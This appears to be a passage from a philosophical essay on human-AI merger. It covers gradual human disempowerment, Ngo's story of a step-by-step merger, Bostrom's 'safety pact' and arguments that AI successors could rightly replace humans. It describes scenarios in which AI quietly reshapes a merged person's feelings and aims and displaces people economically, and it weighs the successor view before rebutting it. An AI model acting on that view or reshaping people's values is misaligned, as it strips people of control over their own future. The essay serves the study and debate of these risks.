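People could also lose control without uploading or merging. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Voters and shoppers push for what they want, but a government that needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers also has its own reasons to educate them and keep them reasonably content. If AI did the work, those reasons would disappear. The nearest existing example is a state that lives on oil revenue and needs little from its citizens. Companies that profit from replacing people could also use the profits to lobby for rules that let them replace more.

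In both Bostrom's scenario and this one, people who hold back lose to people who don't, and no AI needs to plot against anyone, but the outcomes differ. In the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues allow for, people remain conscious and comfortable but no longer influence anything important. In the worst version, people can't afford food or land because AI systems have more profitable uses for those resources.

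A merged system would have a practical reason to maintain its human part for as long as it depended on her. If she contributed no useful ability and took resources to keep alive, only the system's aims would protect her, and she would lose that protection too if the AI had come to control those aims.

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest that hybrids could be a step toward such disempowerment. People will probably compete with human-AI teams before they compete with independent AI agents. If the teams win through efficiency but their work poorly reflects their members' values, important parts of the economy and culture could drift away from human values even while a human still approves everything.

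Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and building AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit people lose by following a rule, the harder they will try to get around it. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks they underestimate resistance, because the feedback in their account only makes things worse, whereas real societies also argue, organise and push back. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people can decline to walk through. He expects the prospect of superintelligence alone to cause serious conflict, perhaps before it arrives.

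He is probably right that an entire society wouldn't gradually lose power without resisting, but resistance would be harder inside a single merged mind. Citizens harmed by their government can object because their opinions are still their own. In a merger, the AI may be changing the feelings that would have led the woman to object. Her family might notice the change, but by then she might not agree with them.

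### A merger made of small steps

Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, published *The Gentle Romance* in January 2025. The story describes a merger in which almost everything goes well. Its hero, a lonely programmer, dislikes the idea of an AI watching him through his smart glasses, but he gives in because the alternatives are annoying. Each later step follows naturally from the one before.

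| Step | What he hands over | What he gains |
|---|---|---|
| He turns on the assistant in his glasses | His privacy | Someone easy to talk to |
| An AI predicts what he would think after longer reflection | Small decisions and some meetings | Days of saved work |
| A scanner reads his brain activity | Thoughts he has never voiced | An understanding of his own fears |
| An implant writes memories into his brain | A private past that nothing can edit | The memories of copies running elsewhere |
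| Computers take over most of his thinking | The central role of his brain | A life that feels fullest while his body sleeps |
| His body dies | His brain | Almost no noticeable change |
| He fuses with his wife, Elena | A mind of his own | Complete closeness |
| The couple join a group mind | Most of their time apart from others | A sense of belonging |

He becomes kinder and happier, makes friends and falls in love. He soon stops needing his brain, but his feelings grow along with the rest of him. The story is therefore a counterexample to the idea that a merger must either discard emotion or keep it as a burden. It also leaves out most of the pressure behind Bostrom's scenario. Billions of people stay in their bodies or remain individuals, and nobody seems to drive them out of existence.

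When the hero dies depends on what he is. If he is his brain, he dies in the hospital beside Elena. He barely notices in the story, but a replica would report the same. If he is a chain of memories and intentions, he could survive the hospital, and his survival first comes into serious doubt when he and Elena become one mind. Later the group mind breaks up to let its members choose whether to settle other stars, and "he" is alone again for the first time in decades. This doesn't prove that he was there all along, because a fused mind could also have divided into two new people who each remembered the old life. If, as Facal holds, a person must endorse a machine's conclusions, trouble could begin much earlier, when an AI starts to tell the hero what he will think.

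That stage shows how hard it can be to separate helping someone from changing him. The predicted voice calls him an idiot, as he often calls himself. He decides to record only gentle messages for a few days. The AI copies them, and its gentler voice makes it easier for him to be gentle. He started the change and it was good for him, but the same loop could have made him crueller or more dependent, and he would have found that natural too.

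He agrees to every step, and the implant's safeguards make him check each edit two or three times. His consent is a strong reason for other people not to stop him, but it can't settle whether he survives, because a person can consent to a procedure that kills him while sincerely believing that it won't.

Consent at each step is also weaker than it looks, because each step shapes the person who agrees to the next. Early in the story, the assistant tells the young man, "You'll look back and love your current self," and at the end he does. But AI helped cause nearly every change in between, so his gratitude doesn't show that his younger self would have agreed to become what he became. Requiring his younger self to approve the whole sequence in advance would be too strict a test, though, because he was unhappy and poorly informed.

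Bostrom suggests a compromise he calls a "safety pact". Before changing herself, a person gives someone she trusts the power to undo changes she would not have approved of. An upload could appoint a copy of its earlier self. The pact would protect against a slide in which each step makes the next seem harmless, because the trusted party doesn't change along with the person. But the trusted party might also reverse an improvement it was too limited to understand, against the wishes of the person who now exists. A time limit on the pact, and regular periods of disconnection while there is still a brain to return to, would reduce both risks.

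### Worthy successors

Some people don't think it matters much whether anyone survives a merger, as long as something better follows. The physicist Max Tegmark reports in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called digital life the desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Page accused Musk of being "speciesist" for putting humans first. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes Musk's October 2026 "bootloader" post. Many readers of the post thought Musk now agreed with Page, though Musk didn't say in it that humans should disappear.

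Serious arguments support the view. If silicon minds can matter as much as biological ones, preferring humans because they are human looks like prejudice. A mind with deeper understanding and greater joys might have a better life than any person, and vast numbers of such minds could exist. Parents usually hope their children will surpass them and don't feel cheated at being outlived. Parfit's view of identity also supports it, since people who think their own survival is a matter of degree have less reason to insist on it. Someone who accepts all this would not consider it a tragedy to discover that the human adds nothing to the merged system.

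Being more capable doesn't make a successor worthy. Bostrom points out that a plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would call that outcome good. A worthy successor would have to be conscious, or at least matter for its own sake, and no test can yet confirm either in an AI. If people made way for machines that experienced nothing, the result could be Bostrom's uninhabited society. The comparison with children also fails in an important way, because children don't need their parents to step aside early.

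Torres objects that people have a right to decide their own future, and says that approximately all of the 8.3 billion people alive don't want AI to take over. Torres cites no survey for this, and the figure can't be exact, since Torres is arguing against people who do want it. But the objection doesn't depend on such a large majority, because even if the successors' lives were wonderful, a few companies wouldn't have the right to end or take over the lives of people who had refused.

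A supporter can accept that and ask only for volunteers, who would merge knowing that they might not survive, much as people risk their lives for causes they believe in. But wanting a worthy successor gives a volunteer no particular reason to merge. She could stay alive and pass on her memories and aims as a record if they would make the new mind better, and otherwise the AI could be a worthy successor without her.
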